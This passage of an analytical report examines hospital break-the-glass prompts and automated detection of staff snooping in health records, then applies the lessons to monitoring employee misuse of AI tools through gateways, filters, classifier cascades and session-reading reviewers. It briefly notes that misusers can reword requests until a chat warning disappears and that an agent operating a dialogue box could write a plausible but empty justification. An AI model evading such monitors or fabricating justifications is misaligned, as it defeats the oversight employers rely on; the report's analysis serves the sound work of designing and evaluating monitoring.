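Some US health systems put the records of all their employees, and of employees' immediate families, behind break-the-glass prompts. The American Medical Association argues against this in *Are restrictions requiring “break-the-glass” EHR functionality to access employees’ patient records necessary* (2025). It points out that HIPAA requires reasonable steps to limit access but does not specifically require these prompts. The prompts take clinicians' time away from patients, so the association recommends restricting only the records of employees who ask for it.

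The association does not oppose the prompts in general. *Myth or fact?* (Henry, 2025) reports that it considers them effective when people outside the health system open shared records, for example in another hospital's emergency department. The association gives no figures for how long the prompts take. The Norwegian experience is a stronger argument for its position, because a prompt that appears too often stops being useful even if it takes only a few seconds.

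The argument for wider use is that staff are tempted to open the records of colleagues and relatives. Protection that employees must request covers only those who know about the option and foresee the problem. By June 2019 Australian patients had set an access code on 27,215 My Health Records, or 0.1% of the total. Hospital employees are presumably better informed, but many would still not ask, and the victims of the Nottingham attacks could not have asked.

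I think it is better to base the prompt on the relationship between the user and the patient, as Kentucky does at the level of whole organisations. A surgeon treating a colleague would then see no warning, but someone from another department who opened the same record would. This requires accurate data on who is treating whom. If the data are poor, clinicians will see prompts for their own patients, and the hospital will have the same problem as in Norway.

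### When a warning deters

A warning that the hospital may audit an access should deter a calculating snooper only if the hospital follows through often enough. *To Warn or Not to Warn* models this as a game between a hospital and an employee. Unlike in the audit games with a fixed review budget described earlier, the hospital also decides, for each suspicious access, whether to warn the user.

Write v for the chance that the hospital audits an access after it has warned the user. G is what the snooper gains if there is no audit, and L is what the snooper loses if there is one. The warning deters if going ahead has an expected payoff of zero or less:

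(1 − v) × G − v × L ≤ 0

which is the same as

v ≥ G / (G + L)

The researchers based their payoffs on an expert's advice. For an employee who opens the record of a patient with the same last name, G is 400 points and L is 2,000, so the hospital has to audit at least 400 / 2,400, or 16.7%, of the accesses that follow a warning. Across the seven types of alert studied, the minimum ranges from about 12% to 19%.

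Suppose the hospital can audit only 10% of the same-name alerts. If it warns everybody, v is 10% and the warning fails. But it can warn a random 60% of these users and use all its audits on that group. Then v is 10 / 60, or 16.7%, which is just enough. The table compares this with silent auditing, using the study's payoffs for the hospital, which gains 100 points for catching a snooper and loses 400 for missing one.

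| For each attempt at snooping | Silent auditing | Warning 60% of users |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the snooper opens the record | 100% | 40% |
| Chance that an audit catches the snooper | 10% | 0% |
| Snooper's expected payoff | 160 | 160 |
| Hospital's expected payoff | −350 | −160 |

The hospital catches nobody but prevents 60% of the snooping with the same number of audits. However, an employee who gets no warning is safe, so a snooper could turn back at each warning and try again until none appears. To counter this, the researchers set aside 1% or 5% of the audits for people who turn back and then return to the record.

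They tested the method on 10.75 million accesses from 56 working days at Vanderbilt in 2017, which produced just over 26,000 alerts, or about 460 a day. When the hospital lost one point for each innocent user who turned back and set aside 1% of audits, warnings improved its expected payoff over silent auditing by 16% with 30 audits a day, 47% with 50 and 77% with 70. With 30 audits a day, a loss of ten points per innocent user who turned back and 5% of audits set aside, the gain was only 2.9%. If this loss is large enough, the best policy is to send no warnings.

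With these payoffs, the hospital could deter every type of snooping without warnings by auditing about 72 of the 460 daily alerts. The largest gain from warnings, 77%, comes when the hospital is only a couple of audits a day short of that number, which makes the gain less impressive.

These gains come from a model in which a single, perfectly rational snooper knows the policy. The logs supplied realistic numbers of alerts, but nobody tested whether the warnings changed real employees' behaviour. People in Porto turned back without knowing the chance of an audit, so a warning can have some effect at first even if the inequality doesn't hold, though that effect may not last. A pop-up sent before an access also carries less information than an email sent after a violation, because the email shows that the hospital has noticed.

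The inequality is a useful test for ordinary break-the-glass systems, which warn everybody who opens a restricted record. With payoffs like Vanderbilt's, a hospital would have to audit roughly one override in six. A hospital with 20 overrides a day can do that easily, but one with 30,000 would need about 5,000 audits a day.

### Stated reasons for AI use

Employers could ask for a reason before an employee uses a less restricted model, uploads a sensitive file or starts an agent with wide permissions. Software can recognise each of these actions before it happens, as a hospital system can recognise a restricted record. Public data seem to be lacking on how often staff override such prompts, what reasons they give and how many of those reasons a person reviews, so the hospital results are the best available guide.

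At a company that builds AI, a tester could name a project before opening a model that lacks the usual safety filters. Someone reviewing the log would have an advantage over a hospital's privacy office, because the log can include everything the tester typed afterwards. If the stated project is a test of chemistry knowledge and the prompts are about breaking into a particular company's network, the mismatch is easy to see. But a chemistry tester who wants the dangerous information for private use could give an accurate project name and send prompts that look like those of other chemistry testers.

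Testers who use such a model every day would also soon treat the prompt as routine. It would make more sense for them to register the project once and see a prompt only when they go beyond the project, for example by using a model it doesn't cover.

For file uploads, the employer can set the prompt to appear when a file has a confidentiality label. An employee who uploads a file marked "client confidential" would have to name the client's matter and say why the task needs the file. The prompt won't appear if nobody has labelled the file, or if the employee copies its text into the chat and the software checks only labels. If the firm labels nearly every document confidential, staff will see the prompt at almost every upload and ignore it.

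Reasons are harder to collect for an agent's actions, because an employee can't give one for each of several hundred actions. A single reason given at the start would cover actions that the employee never expected. The employer could instead ask when the agent first needs access beyond its original task, such as a payroll folder when the task is to book a meeting. The employee has to answer personally, because an agent that can operate the dialogue box may write a plausible reason that reveals nothing about what the employee wanted.

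Ordinary chat has no obvious place for a break-the-glass prompt. A hospital knows that a record belongs to a celebrity before anyone opens it, but an employer doesn't know that a chat request is improper until the employee has written it. The software therefore has to classify the text, and its false alarms interrupt legitimate work. At the invented firm described earlier, the original detector would send warnings to about 2,000 innocent users and nine guilty ones a day. If the innocent users turned back as often as those at Vanderbilt, they would abandon about 370 legitimate requests a day.

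A warning in a chat also helps a misuser learn what the detector looks for. They can reword the request until the warning no longer appears, or type it into another chatbot on their phone. A nurse who wants to read a former partner's record, by contrast, has to open that record, and can't avoid the restriction by describing the patient differently.

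## Automated detection of improper access to patient records

Staff can open most hospital records without giving a reason, so software that searches the access log has to use other data to infer whether they had one. It can apply fixed rules, look for a legitimate reason, imitate the past judgements of security officers or search for unusual behaviour. Each method misses different kinds of snooping, and all of them produce more alerts than a small privacy office can read.

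### Rules based on warning signs

In July 2026, after press reports of snooping, the chief executive of NHS England wrote to NHS trusts asking for a tougher approach. The letter, *Preventing unlawful access to patient records*, came with guidance for the staff who manage patient information. That guidance, *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals*, lists eleven warning signs that a hospital can turn into detection rules. Only the first column of this table comes from the guidance.

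| Warning sign | Extra data the rule needs | A proper access that would match |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's own record, or one in the same name | Staff names | A patient who happens to share the name |
| A person who has died | Dates of death | A review of the death |
| A record inactive for over a year | Date of last activity | A former patient who comes back |
| Several records with the same surname | Patients' names | A family that attends together |
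| A colleague | Staff list | Treatment of the colleague |
| A relative | Family links | An emergency in a small hospital |
| Someone who lives nearby | Home addresses | Any local patient |
| A locally or nationally known person | A list that somebody updates | The person's own care team |
| A child, if the employee's role doesn't involve children | Job roles | A child in the emergency department |
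| An unusually high number of records | The employee's past activity | A clerk preparing a large clinic |
| Unusually many accesses to one record | The patient's past activity | A long stay in intensive care |

To apply a rule, the software compares each log entry with the extra data. For the neighbour rule, it looks up the employee's address in the personnel file and the patient's address in the record, and raises an alert if the distance between them is below a set limit. The alert shows which rule triggered it, so the reviewer has a specific suspicion to check. Trusts without automatic monitoring can apply some rules by hand, for example by comparing a list of recently opened records with a list of long-inactive ones.

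The records of the people killed in Nottingham would have matched at least two of the signs, because the patients had died and were nationally known. But a nurse who opens the record of a former partner across the city may match none of them. Missing data also cause failures, since a hospital without a list of its employees' relatives has to guess from surnames and addresses, and will overlook a sister who has married and moved away.

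Coincidences produce many of the false alarms. Fabbri and LeFevre report that in one week at the University of Michigan, about 12,000 employees opened the records of 124,000 patients, in about 500,000 different employee-patient pairs. Suppose that one random pair in 1,000 shares a surname. A rule that flags shared surnames would then produce about 500 alerts a week even if nobody looked up a relative. If the hospital got 600 alerts, chance would explain about 500 of them, and ordinary treatment would explain some of the rest.

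Many hospitals adopted auditing rules because they seemed logical, with little research into whether they worked. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*, Hedda and colleagues (2018) studied 8 million accesses from one week to find out how useful each rule was. They looked at how often high-risk patterns occurred, such as staff opening the records of relatives or co-workers, and ranked the rules by potential risk. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which alerts to read first, but not to estimate what share of snooping the rules catch.

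A related thesis, *Flagging and Ranking Suspicious Accesses in Electronic Health Record Systems*, criticises fixed rules for ignoring the statistical properties of the data. It proposes a trained model that also uses the clinical context of each access.

Rules also need a clear definition of misuse. A doctor who opens a former patient's record to check whether a diagnosis was right would match the rule on inactive records, and hospitals may disagree about whether that is snooping. The British Medical Association asked NHS England to clarify when doctors may look up individual patients. In August NHS England updated its guidance with examples of lawful and unlawful access, according to *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records* (Pye, 2026).

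### Explanation-based auditing

Fabbri and LeFevre's software looks for a legitimate reason for each access and leaves reviewers with the accesses it can't explain. An access counts as explained if the hospital's data contain a chain of links from the patient to the employee who opened the record.

Suppose the log shows that Dr Dave opened Alice's record on 3 January. The software checks this in three steps:

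1. It takes the patient's name, Alice, from the log entry.
2. It searches the appointments table for Alice and finds an appointment on 3 January with Dr Dave.
3. It compares the doctor in the appointment with the user in the log entry. They match, so it marks the access as explained and prints "Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave".

If Alice's only appointment had been with another doctor, the chain would not have reached Dr Dave, and the access would have stayed unexplained unless another link existed. The same query works for every doctor and every appointment, so Fabbri and LeFevre call it a template. Their software can also find templates automatically by searching for chains that explain at least 1% of accesses. It produced 277 templates from six days of data, few enough for an administrator to read and approve.

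Appointments don't explain why Nurse Nick, who works with Dr Dave, opened the same record. The Michigan database did not show who worked with whom, so the researchers inferred it from the log. For each patient whose record two employees had both opened, they added

1 / n²

to the strength of the link between those employees, where n is the number of employees who opened that patient's record. Two people who were the only ones to open a record gain 1/4, while two of ten gain only 1/100. A clustering program then sorted the staff into groups with strong links. One group clearly matched the cancer centre. Another matched psychiatric care and included medical students who were on a psychiatric rotation that week, which is why a hospital has to keep updating the groups.

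With these groups, the software explained over 94% of accesses on the last day of the week. At 4 million accesses a week, the remaining 6% could still be as many as 240,000 entries, or about 34,000 a day, slightly more than the number of alerts from Vanderbilt's rules. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,000 full-time staff.

The 94% also depends heavily on repeat accesses, which make up most of the log. The software treats an employee's earlier access to a patient's record as an explanation for opening it again. Appointments, visits and documents explained only about 11% of first accesses. With work groups and data on laboratory tests, medication and radiology added, the software explained 73% of first accesses on the last day. If that share held for all 500,000 pairings in the week, about 135,000 would still lack an explanation.

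Treating an earlier access as a reason for a later one is a serious weakness, because once a snooper has opened a record, all their later accesses to it count as justified. This template would have cleared nearly all the repeat violations in the email trial by Jiang and colleagues. It would be safer to classify a repeat access the same way as the first.

The software can also clear improper accesses in other ways. If a psychiatric nurse's neighbour becomes a patient on the nurse's ward, the software accepts the nurse's work group as an explanation for opening the record, even if the nurse isn't involved in the neighbour's care. A surgeon who has an appointment with a patient could read old notes about the patient's pregnancy out of curiosity, and the software would clear this too, because the templates check whether the employee has a link to the patient but not whether the employee needed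 that part of the record.

To measure wrongly cleared accesses, Fabbri and LeFevre mixed the real log with an equal number of fake entries, each pairing a random employee with a random patient. When they used data on appointments, visits and documents, about 93% of the accesses explained through the broadest work groups were real. When they added the other hospital data, this fell to 66%, so about a third of the explained accesses were fake. Snooping is probably harder to tell from proper access than these fakes are, because snoopers often look up people close to them, such as colleagues or neighbours, who are more likely than a random patient to have some connection with the employee's department.

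In a later version, described in *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information*, Fabbri and Lefevre (2013) also used patients' diagnoses to explain accesses. In his slides *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses*, Fabbri (2017) promises to filter out 95–99% of accesses and rank the rest by suspiciousness. He founded a company in this field, so the promise needs independent confirmation. Even if it is accurate, 40,000 to 200,000 of every 4 million accesses would remain, and the ranking would largely determine which of them anyone reads.

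### Models trained on past judgements

A hospital that has investigated many accesses can train a model to predict what its investigators would decide. In 2011 Boxwala and colleagues did this with logistic regression, and Kim and colleagues then added clustering and rules. *Detecting inappropriate access to electronic health records using collaborative filtering* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) describes both studies and reuses the data collected for the second.

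The data came from two Boston hospitals, which logged 34.1 million accesses over six months of 2009. Security officers labelled 1,504 of these, marking roughly 190 as violations and the rest as proper. The researchers compiled 37 features for each access, such as whether the employee was a physician, whether the patient had visited a clinic within a week and whether the employee and patient shared a surname.

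Logistic regression gives each feature a weight and combines them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = constant + sum of (weight × feature)

Suppose the constant is −2, a shared surname adds 2, an administrative job adds 1 and a recent clinic visit subtracts 3. If a clerk opens the record of a patient with the same surname and no recent visit, z is 1 and the score is 0.73. If the patient visited a clinic this week, z is −2 and the score falls to 0.12. Training finds the weights that best reproduce the officers' labels.

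On the labelled accesses, logistic regression ranked a random violation above a random proper access 97% of the time. Menon and colleagues don't quote its sensitivity (the share of violations that raise an alert) directly, but it was at least about 79% at the default threshold. The geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity (the share of proper accesses that raise no alert) was 0.89 there, so their product was about 0.79, and sensitivity can't be lower than that product because specificity can't exceed 1.

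The area under the precision-recall curve, which roughly averages precision over different levels of sensitivity, was 0.89. But one in eight of the labelled accesses was a violation, and precision falls when violations are rarer. If only 1 access in 10,000 were improper, a model with 90% precision on the labelled data would have a precision of about 0.6%, assuming its error rates stayed the same.

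The error rates might change, because the labelled accesses were far from a random sample. According to Menon and colleagues, officers tended to label conspicuous violations, which are presumably easier to detect than typical ones. The officers also picked suspicious employees and then sampled their accesses, so each employee in the data had either only violations or none. A model could therefore do well by recognising types of employee, but it would then fail to distinguish a nurse's one improper access from the nurse's ordinary work.

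Menon and colleagues tried to improve the predictions with collaborative filtering, a method that online shops use to recommend products. Their version learns from labels, although researchers often group collaborative filtering with anomaly detection because it compares people with similar people. The model gives each employee and patient a numerical profile and adjusts the profiles until they reproduce the known verdicts. The suspicion score combines the ordinary features, the fit between the two profiles, and separate terms for how often that employee and that patient were involved in violations. If staff have snooped on a patient before, later accesses to that patient's record get a higher score.

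The researchers replaced individual identities with groups of similar employees and patients, because the model would otherwise have memorised which employees the officers had labelled as violators. Collaborative filtering combined with the ordinary features ranked violations correctly 99% of the time, compared with 97% for logistic regression. When both methods were set to catch almost every violation, collaborative filtering had less than a quarter of logistic regression's false-alarm rate.

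I would treat this improvement cautiously. The groups alone gave a figure of 99%. If some groups contained only a few labelled employees, knowing an employee's group would reveal much of what the officers had decided about that employee. It would be fairer to train the model on some employees and test it on others.

Labelling an access also takes a lot of work, since an officer might have to make several phone calls, interview the employee's supervisor and search several computer systems. The hospitals labelled fewer than 1 in 10,000 accesses, and a model trained on so few cases can easily miss a kind of snooping that the officers never investigated.

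Towards the end of the study by Boxwala and colleagues, the hospital group investigated predictions from the earlier Boston model and sanctioned some employees, one of whom faced dismissal. These sanctions are better evidence that the model could find misuse than any ranking score, although Menon and colleagues do not report how many alerts the group investigated or what share proved to be violations.

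*Securing electronic health records against insider threats* reports that a model trained at a British hospital classified about 99% of accesses correctly. But accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model detects misuse when misuse is rare. If 1% of accesses are improper, software that never raises an alert is also 99% accurate.

### Anomaly detection

Anomaly detection looks only for unusual behaviour, so it doesn't need verdicts from past investigations. An early system by Chen and Malin compared each employee with others who opened similar records. Fabbri and LeFevre object that this looks for unusual employees, whereas snooping may be a single access by someone who otherwise behaves well. The incidents reported at the Nottingham trust support their objection, since many involved one employee opening one record.

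Regular snooping can also be hard to detect by comparing an employee's activity with their own past activity. If somebody has opened neighbours' records every week for three years, doing so is part of their usual pattern. Comparing them with colleagues might still expose them, provided the colleagues don't do the same.

Some recent systems use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each log entry into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. It learns to reconstruct common patterns well and makes larger errors on unusual ones. The software measures the error as

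error = sum of (original value − reconstructed value)²

and raises an alert if it exceeds a threshold.

*Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) tested a variational autoencoder. It caught 106 of 113 anomalies and raised 9 false alarms among 1,887 normal entries, giving a sensitivity of 94% and a precision of 92%. Isolation Forest, a standard alternative, had a sensitivity of 80% and a precision of 82%.

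The researchers invented all the data. They began with 2,000 log entries for 50 fictitious employees, enlarged the set by varying those entries, and created anomalies by assigning employees to unusual departments or giving them abnormally high numbers of records. One sample anomaly is a neurology doctor who viewed eight records at 7:23 in the morning, which on a real ward could easily be preparation for the morning round.

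The entries also did not identify the patient. They contained the number of records opened, the time, the department and the type of action. If a nurse opened a former partner's record during a normal shift, the entry would look like any other. The system might detect someone who downloads hundreds of records, but it lacks the information to recognise ordinary snooping.

The alert threshold is another problem. Iqbal and colleagues set it at the error that 5% of the training entries exceeded. This suited a test in which about 1 entry in 18 was an anomaly. On a real log, a threshold chosen this way would flag about 5% of entries however rare misuse was. A hospital with 4 million accesses a week would get about 200,000 alerts. It could choose a stricter threshold, but the published sensitivity would no longer apply.

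Detection is harder when several hospitals and clinics share records, because each may hold only part of the information needed to explain an access. Hoang simulated such an exchange among eight organisations and compared simple rules with Isolation Forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random and flags as unusual any entry it can isolate in a few splits.

The results are too inconsistent to show which method is better. According to the abstract, the rules found every anomaly in the set of 500 sessions, but according to the results section they found none. In the results section, Isolation Forest found 23% of the anomalies and flagged 7% of normal sessions. Those rates would give about 23 real alerts and 28 false ones, a precision of 45%, but the stated precision is about 77%. On a larger set, the rules found about 48% of anomalies and Isolation Forest about 9%.

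Even if the figures had been consistent, they would have had limited value. Hoang planted the same kinds of anomaly that the rules checked for, such as access more than 14 days after discharge, and gave Isolation Forest the share of sessions that were anomalous. A hospital doesn't know that share, and estimating it is one of the main reasons to audit.

Results on simulated data can also vary greatly with the test design. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* applied several methods to simulated hospital logs, and the best precision was 0.655 in one set-up and 0.998 in another.

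### Testing detectors on real snooping

We can't rank these methods by their published scores, because the researchers used different stand-ins for snooping: random pairings in Michigan, accesses that officers had chosen to examine in Boston, and anomalies of their own design in the 2026 studies. The Michigan and Boston studies at least used real logs, but each study's logs came from a single hospital organisation. A model that has learned how one hospital schedules its staff may produce many more false alarms at another.

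The Nottingham investigation could provide a better test of these methods. The trust examined everyone who had opened the dead victims' records, so no detector had influenced which cases it looked at. Researchers could run each method on the same log entries and count how many of the 25 or more disciplined staff and how many of the 50 cleared staff it flagged.

The test would be small, and the victims were so well known that a rule flagging access to famous patients' records would flag everyone who opened them, including staff who had cared for those patients. Adding confirmed cases that began with complaints from ordinary patients would make the test more realistic, because they would include snooping by neighbours and former partners.

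A live trial should also include a random sample of accesses that raised no alert, since investigating alerts alone measures precision but not sensitivity. The privacy officers should not know which accesses the software flagged. If the hospital later retrains the model on their verdicts, this sample would also provide examples of snooping that the old version missed.

### Data on why an access was needed

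The more useful systems had data about the patient's care and the employee's part in it. When the Michigan researchers added laboratory, medication and radiology records without changing their method, the share of first accesses that the simplest templates explained rose from 13% to 34%. The Boston model could take account of a recent clinic visit, but the autoencoder could not because its data did not include the patient.

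In *Cybersecurity 'context' matters when protecting patient data, expert says*, Siwicki quotes Fabbri's argument that the industry should examine the context of accesses, not just count them. Fabbri sells software based on this idea, but the Michigan results support the idea. Context also helps explain accesses that don't coincide with appointments. If the software looks only for an appointment on the same day, a doctor who writes up a visit the next morning may seem to have opened the record for no reason.

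A hospital can use the unexplained accesses to find out which data it lacks. In Michigan, many came from anaesthetists and from nurses who help with intravenous lines throughout the hospital. These nurses rarely have appointments with patients, but a list of the jobs they were called to would explain much of their work. In an exchange between organisations, referrals could explain accesses in the same way. In Hoang's simulation, Isolation Forest's scores depended most on whether the access came from an organisation other than the patient's usual one. Hoang recommends recording referrals in the log so that fewer proper accesses look suspicious.

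These data are often spread across systems that don't share employee or patient numbers. Even the Michigan researchers had to match two different sets of staff identifiers before they could combine their tables. NHS England advises organisations in shared-care arrangements to establish in advance where the relevant logs are, who can see them and how to request them. If a hospital buys detection software without doing this work, most of its alerts may concern staff whose reasons for access are recorded in a system the software can't read.

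## Automated detection of misuse in AI prompt logs

Software that detects misuse of hospital records works best when it can look up the reason for each access, such as an appointment or a referral. Employers keep no such record of the reasons for prompts, but they know each employee's role, and often which projects, support tickets and customers the employee is working on.

### Context for judging a prompt

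In a hypothetical example, three employees at a payments company might send the same prompt: "List customer 88213's card payments since January and say where she usually goes on Friday evenings."

| Employee | Works on fraud | Has an open ticket for this customer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst investigating the theft of the customer's card | Yes | Yes | Proper |
| Analyst who used to date the customer | Yes | No | Misuse |
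| Marketing manager who used to date the customer | No | No | Misuse |

The prompt is the same in every row, so software that reads only the prompt can't tell these employees apart. If it also has their roles, it can flag the marketing manager, but it will clear both analysts. To separate the analysts, it has to take the customer number from the prompt and check the ticketing system for an open ticket about that customer that belongs to the sender. Explanation-based auditing links patients to hospital staff in much the same way.

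Tickets are weaker evidence than appointments. An analyst who can open a ticket without a report from the customer can create an excuse, and one with a genuine ticket can still ask about Friday evenings out of curiosity. Much of what people ask an AI assistant, such as shortening an email, isn't related to any ticket. Detecting other kinds of misuse requires other data. For example, a reviewer would have needed the exam timetable to recognise the KPMG partner's question as misuse.

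Some large employers already collect part of this context. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's staff and software send millions of requests a day to more than 100 AI models. Each request made for a person carries that person's identity, which the gateway checks against the company's reporting lines. Some of these requests also carry a label for the platform and workflow they came from. PayPal built the system to control spending, access to models and the release of sensitive data, and the paper describes no search for misuse by staff. But a firm with such records could connect them to its ticketing system.

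Requests from business applications identify only the application, not the person using it. If somebody typed the Friday-evening question into a customer-service program, the employer would need that program's own records to find out who had typed it.

### Pattern matching for sensitive data

The cheapest method searches each prompt for text in a recognisable format. To find payment card numbers, for example, software looks for a run of 16 digits and applies the checksum that card issuers build into the last digit. The software returns the matching text and its type, and can raise an alert or stop the prompt before it leaves the company. A random number passes the checksum one time in ten, so a company with 16-digit order numbers would get many false alarms.

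Many secrets have no fixed format. Sasidharan and colleagues point out that whether a date or a number is sensitive can depend on the sentence it appears in. PayPal therefore combines pattern rules with a model that uses the surrounding words as context. Each use of AI has its own policy, which can block the prompt, mask the sensitive part, or replace it with a realistic substitute and restore the original in the answer. *SafeGPT* (2026) describes a similar filter with a stage trained on company data to recognise the names of internal projects.

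Such filters still miss a lot. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested one on messages that AI agents send each other. Without the filter, protected information reached an agent that should not have had it in 96.7% of cases. With the filter, this fell to 29.25%, and the detector had missed the information in nearly all of those cases, which implies a sensitivity of roughly 70%. Agents often paraphrase what they pass on, so a filter might do better on staff who paste whole documents.

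A match also shows only that sensitive data are present. The employer may want staff to paste customer details into an approved tool, so the precision of these alerts depends on how clearly the employer has specified which data may go into which tool. Pattern matching would not flag the Friday-evening prompt, or at most would flag the customer number, which all three employees typed.

### Classifiers on each prompt

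A classifier is a model trained to score text for one or more forbidden categories, and it raises an alert when a score exceeds a threshold. The lowest published flag rate on real traffic is 0.05%, from an Anthropic system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The system scores each prompt together with the answer, as the model writes it, for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version flagged 0.38%.

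Hardly any users ask for help with such weapons, so most of these flags are presumably false alarms, and the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05%. At that rate, the invented firm described earlier, with 200,000 prompts a day, would get about 100 alerts a day, twice as many as its staff can review. The firm would also need classifiers for several other kinds of misuse, each of which would add more false alarms, and "improper use of customer data" is much harder to define than "instructions for a nerve agent".

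The low flag rate also doesn't show what share of misuse the classifier catches. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) provides a rare, partial measure of that share in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The study compared the company's older safety classifiers with a language model's judgement and looked for topics on which the two disagreed. The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a group of requests for novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. These percentages treat the language model's judgement as correct, so they are only as accurate as that judgement.

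Running a large classifier on everything is expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues arranged classifiers in a cascade:

1. A small, cheap classifier scores every exchange, with a low threshold.
2. The roughly 10% that it flags go to a larger and more accurate classifier.
3. Only exchanges that the larger classifier flags count as alerts.

The final version replaced the small classifier with a calculation on numbers the chatbot already produces while writing its answer. This made the system 40 times cheaper than running one large classifier on everything. An employer that rents a model over the internet normally can't see those numbers, so it would have to pay for a separate first stage.

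A cheap first stage can also miss real cases. *Escalate or Close* (2026) tested cascades for detecting attacks in requests sent to websites. A language model that read every request escalated 98% of recent attacks. When a set of rules first selected the most suspicious fifth of traffic for the model to read, the cascade escalated only 73%. An employer that uses a cascade to save money should check what its first stage discards.

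### Models that read whole sessions

A language model can read a long session together with the employer's policy and whatever is known about the employee, then judge whether there was misuse and explain why. Suppose an AI agent is about to email a supplier a spreadsheet containing figures that it copied earlier in the session from a folder reserved for the board. The email itself looks ordinary, so a classifier given only the email could not detect the problem.

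*LatentRiskBench* (2026) describes how such a review can work for agents in companies. The reviewing model receives the user's request, the earlier steps of the session, facts about the environment, the proposed action and the list of policies. It must first establish the relevant facts, without assuming any that the session doesn't support, and then decide whether the action would break a policy. It returns a verdict, the policy concerned, the facts it relied on and a short explanation that connects them. For comparison, the benchmark includes a reviewer that is given only the action.

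The explanation helps whoever has to confirm the alert. A reviewer who receives "step 4 copied from the board folder, step 9 sends to an outside address" can check both claims in a minute or two, but one who receives only a suspicion score of 0.87 has no specific claim to check.

Reading everything this way is affordable. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025), a study of sensitive remarks left in the source files of 100,000 academic papers, estimated that reading 224 million tokens (words or pieces of words) would cost about $16 with an open model and over $280 with GPT-5, not counting the model's output. If a prompt and its answer average 500 tokens, the invented firm would pay between $7 and $125 a day at those prices.

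### Language models on insider-threat data

Several teams have tested whether language models can find malicious employees in ordinary computer logs, which record logins, copied files, emails and visited websites. The task is similar to finding misuse in prompt logs, and the tests provide sensitivity and false-alarm rates, which are hard to find for staff prompts. All the data in the table are synthetic. CERT r5.2, the most popular dataset, simulates 18 months at a company with 2,000 employees, of whom 99 do something malicious.

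| Study | Models | Share of test data that was malicious | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | DeepSeek and others | Roughly 40% | 99.3% | 1.9% |
| Gelman and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1% | 100% | 10% |
| Gelman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1% | 100% | 44% |
| Alghamdi and colleagues | Llama 8B with DeepSeek 32B | 46% | 94% | 86% |

The best figures come from *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system built for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. Several models vote on each log entry, and the votes of those that did well in tests count for more. Another program repeatedly rewrites the models' instructions to improve the results. If it applied to prompts, even a false-alarm rate of 1.9% would give the invented firm almost 4,000 false alerts a day.

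On both versions of the dataset, the system's reported result is identical to that of the best single model, so the voting seems to have added nothing. Choosing that model in advance would be difficult. With the same instructions, false-alarm rates ranged from about 2% to 64% across models, and one model's rate was 16% on the older version of the data but 1.9% on the newer one. An employer that chose its model using someone else's test data could easily get several times as many alerts as it expected.

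Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used a more realistic mixture, with four malicious entries among 385. Claude and GPT-4o both found all four in each of three runs. Four cases are too few to establish perfect sensitivity, since a detector that catches half of all misuse would find all four about one time in sixteen. Precision was about 9% for Claude and 2% for GPT-4o. Claude had written the logs, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

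Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026), in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, divided each user's log into overlapping windows of ten events. One model gave each window 17 risk scores, covering behaviour such as using USB sticks or working outside normal hours, and another read the scores in order and labelled each window. The best version had a precision of 49%, but 46% of the windows were malicious, so flagging every window would have been nearly as precise. On a second dataset, which simulates outside hackers who have entered a network, the best version did no better than chance.

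On the same dataset, the same DeepSeek model had a false-alarm rate of 1.9% in tests by Li and colleagues and 67% or more when Alghamdi and colleagues used it for both steps. The two studies used different instructions and units of analysis, and Alghamdi and colleagues made the task harder by taking their harmless windows from just before and after the malicious ones. Still, the gap is so large that neither rate is a good forecast for a real company.

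These studies used models that were small or are now old, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025), models given only instructions are generally worse at detecting anomalies in logs than models trained to do it, but they don't need training data. This is a big advantage for most employers, because they have few confirmed cases to train on.

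The only evidence from a live workplace concerns workload. Li and colleagues report that their system cut the log entries Xiaohongshu's security staff had to analyse by about 90%. They do not report how many malicious employees it caught or missed, so the entries staff no longer analyse could include some misuse.

### Baselines for each user or role

Software can also compare an employee's activity with their own past or with that of colleagues in the same role. Alghamdi and colleagues tested the comparison with a user's own past. Their software turned each window of events into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content, and measured how closely two windows a and b resemble each other with

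similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

which is 1 if the lists are proportional and lower the more they differ. It searched up to 500 earlier windows from the same user and gave the model the three most similar ones, along with figures for how unusual the current window was.

When the DeepSeek model did both steps, adding this history reduced the share of harmless windows it flagged from 87% to 67%. It also reduced the model's sensitivity from about 90% to 73%, so the model missed more than twice as much misuse. The history made the model raise fewer alerts overall but only slightly improved its ability to distinguish misuse from normal work.

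Comparing employees' prompts with their colleagues' would probably expose a marketing manager who asks about a customer's Friday evenings, because nobody else in marketing asks such things. It would not expose a fraud analyst who asks the same question, since prompts about customers' movements are normal in that job. Many false alarms would come from people who change projects and from new employees, who have no prompt history. Staff are also still finding new uses for AI, so last month's prompts may be a poor guide to this month's.

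### Clustering

Clustering finds common patterns in a large number of conversations without showing anyone the text. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the origin of this approach for AI assistants. It works in five steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups similar ones.
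3. It discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts.
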